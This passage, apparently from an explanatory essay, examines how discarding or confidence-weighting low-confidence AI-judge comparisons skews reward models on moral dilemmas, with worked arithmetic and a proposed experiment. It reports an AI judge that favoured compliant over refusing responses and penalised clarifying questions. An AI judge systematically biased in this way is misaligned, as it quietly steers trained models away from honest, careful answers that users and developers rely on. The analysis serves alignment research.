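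Reducing toxicity is a different goal from giving good advice on a dilemma. If a team discards every comparison like the daughter's, the model will answer her by generalising from easier cases, such as ones where honesty has no downside. The model may still be decisive, as Chen, Yang and colleagues' translation model was on close pairs after training only on clear ones.

Low weights have a similar effect. If dilemmas again make up 5 percent of the data, and the judge gives 0.55 on them and 0.95 on everything else, the weights are 0.10 and 0.90. The dilemmas then have only 0.6 percent of the total weight.

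### How confident biases gain influence

Like abstention, weighting can skew the data towards one value. Suppose a reward model learns a single trade-off between honesty and kindness from 100 dilemmas. In 80 of them the judge slightly prefers the kinder response, at 0.55, and in the other 20 it strongly prefers the more honest one, at 0.95.

Honesty wins 20 percent of the time with hard labels, and its average probability with soft labels is 0.55. Under CW-PO, the weights of the honest verdicts add up to 18 and those of the kind verdicts to 8, so honesty gets 69 percent of the total weight. If the team discards every verdict with confidence below 0.60, honesty wins 100 percent of those that remain. Weighting divides the soft labels' 5-point margin above 50 percent by the average weight of 0.26, which increases the margin to 19 points.

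That is an improvement if the judge is confident because it has noticed something important in those 20 cases, but harmful if it is confident because the honest responses were longer. Zhang and colleagues found strong leanings of this sort in an AI judge. On disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. Among the most divisive prompts in one benchmark, a response that asked the user for clarification lost five times out of six. If the judge is also confident in such verdicts, weighting will train the model away from asking the daughter what her father would want to know.

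No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how discarding or down-weighting low-confidence comparisons affects a model's behaviour on moral dilemmas. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers even try to train a model's answers towards a distribution of human values, so there is little related work to draw on. Researchers could test the effect by training four models, repeating each run several times: one on all the comparisons, one without the least confident tenth, one without a random tenth, and one on all the comparisons weighted by confidence. They could then compare the models' answers on new dilemmas with the votes of a large group of people, and check separately whether the models had begun to favour any one principle more often.
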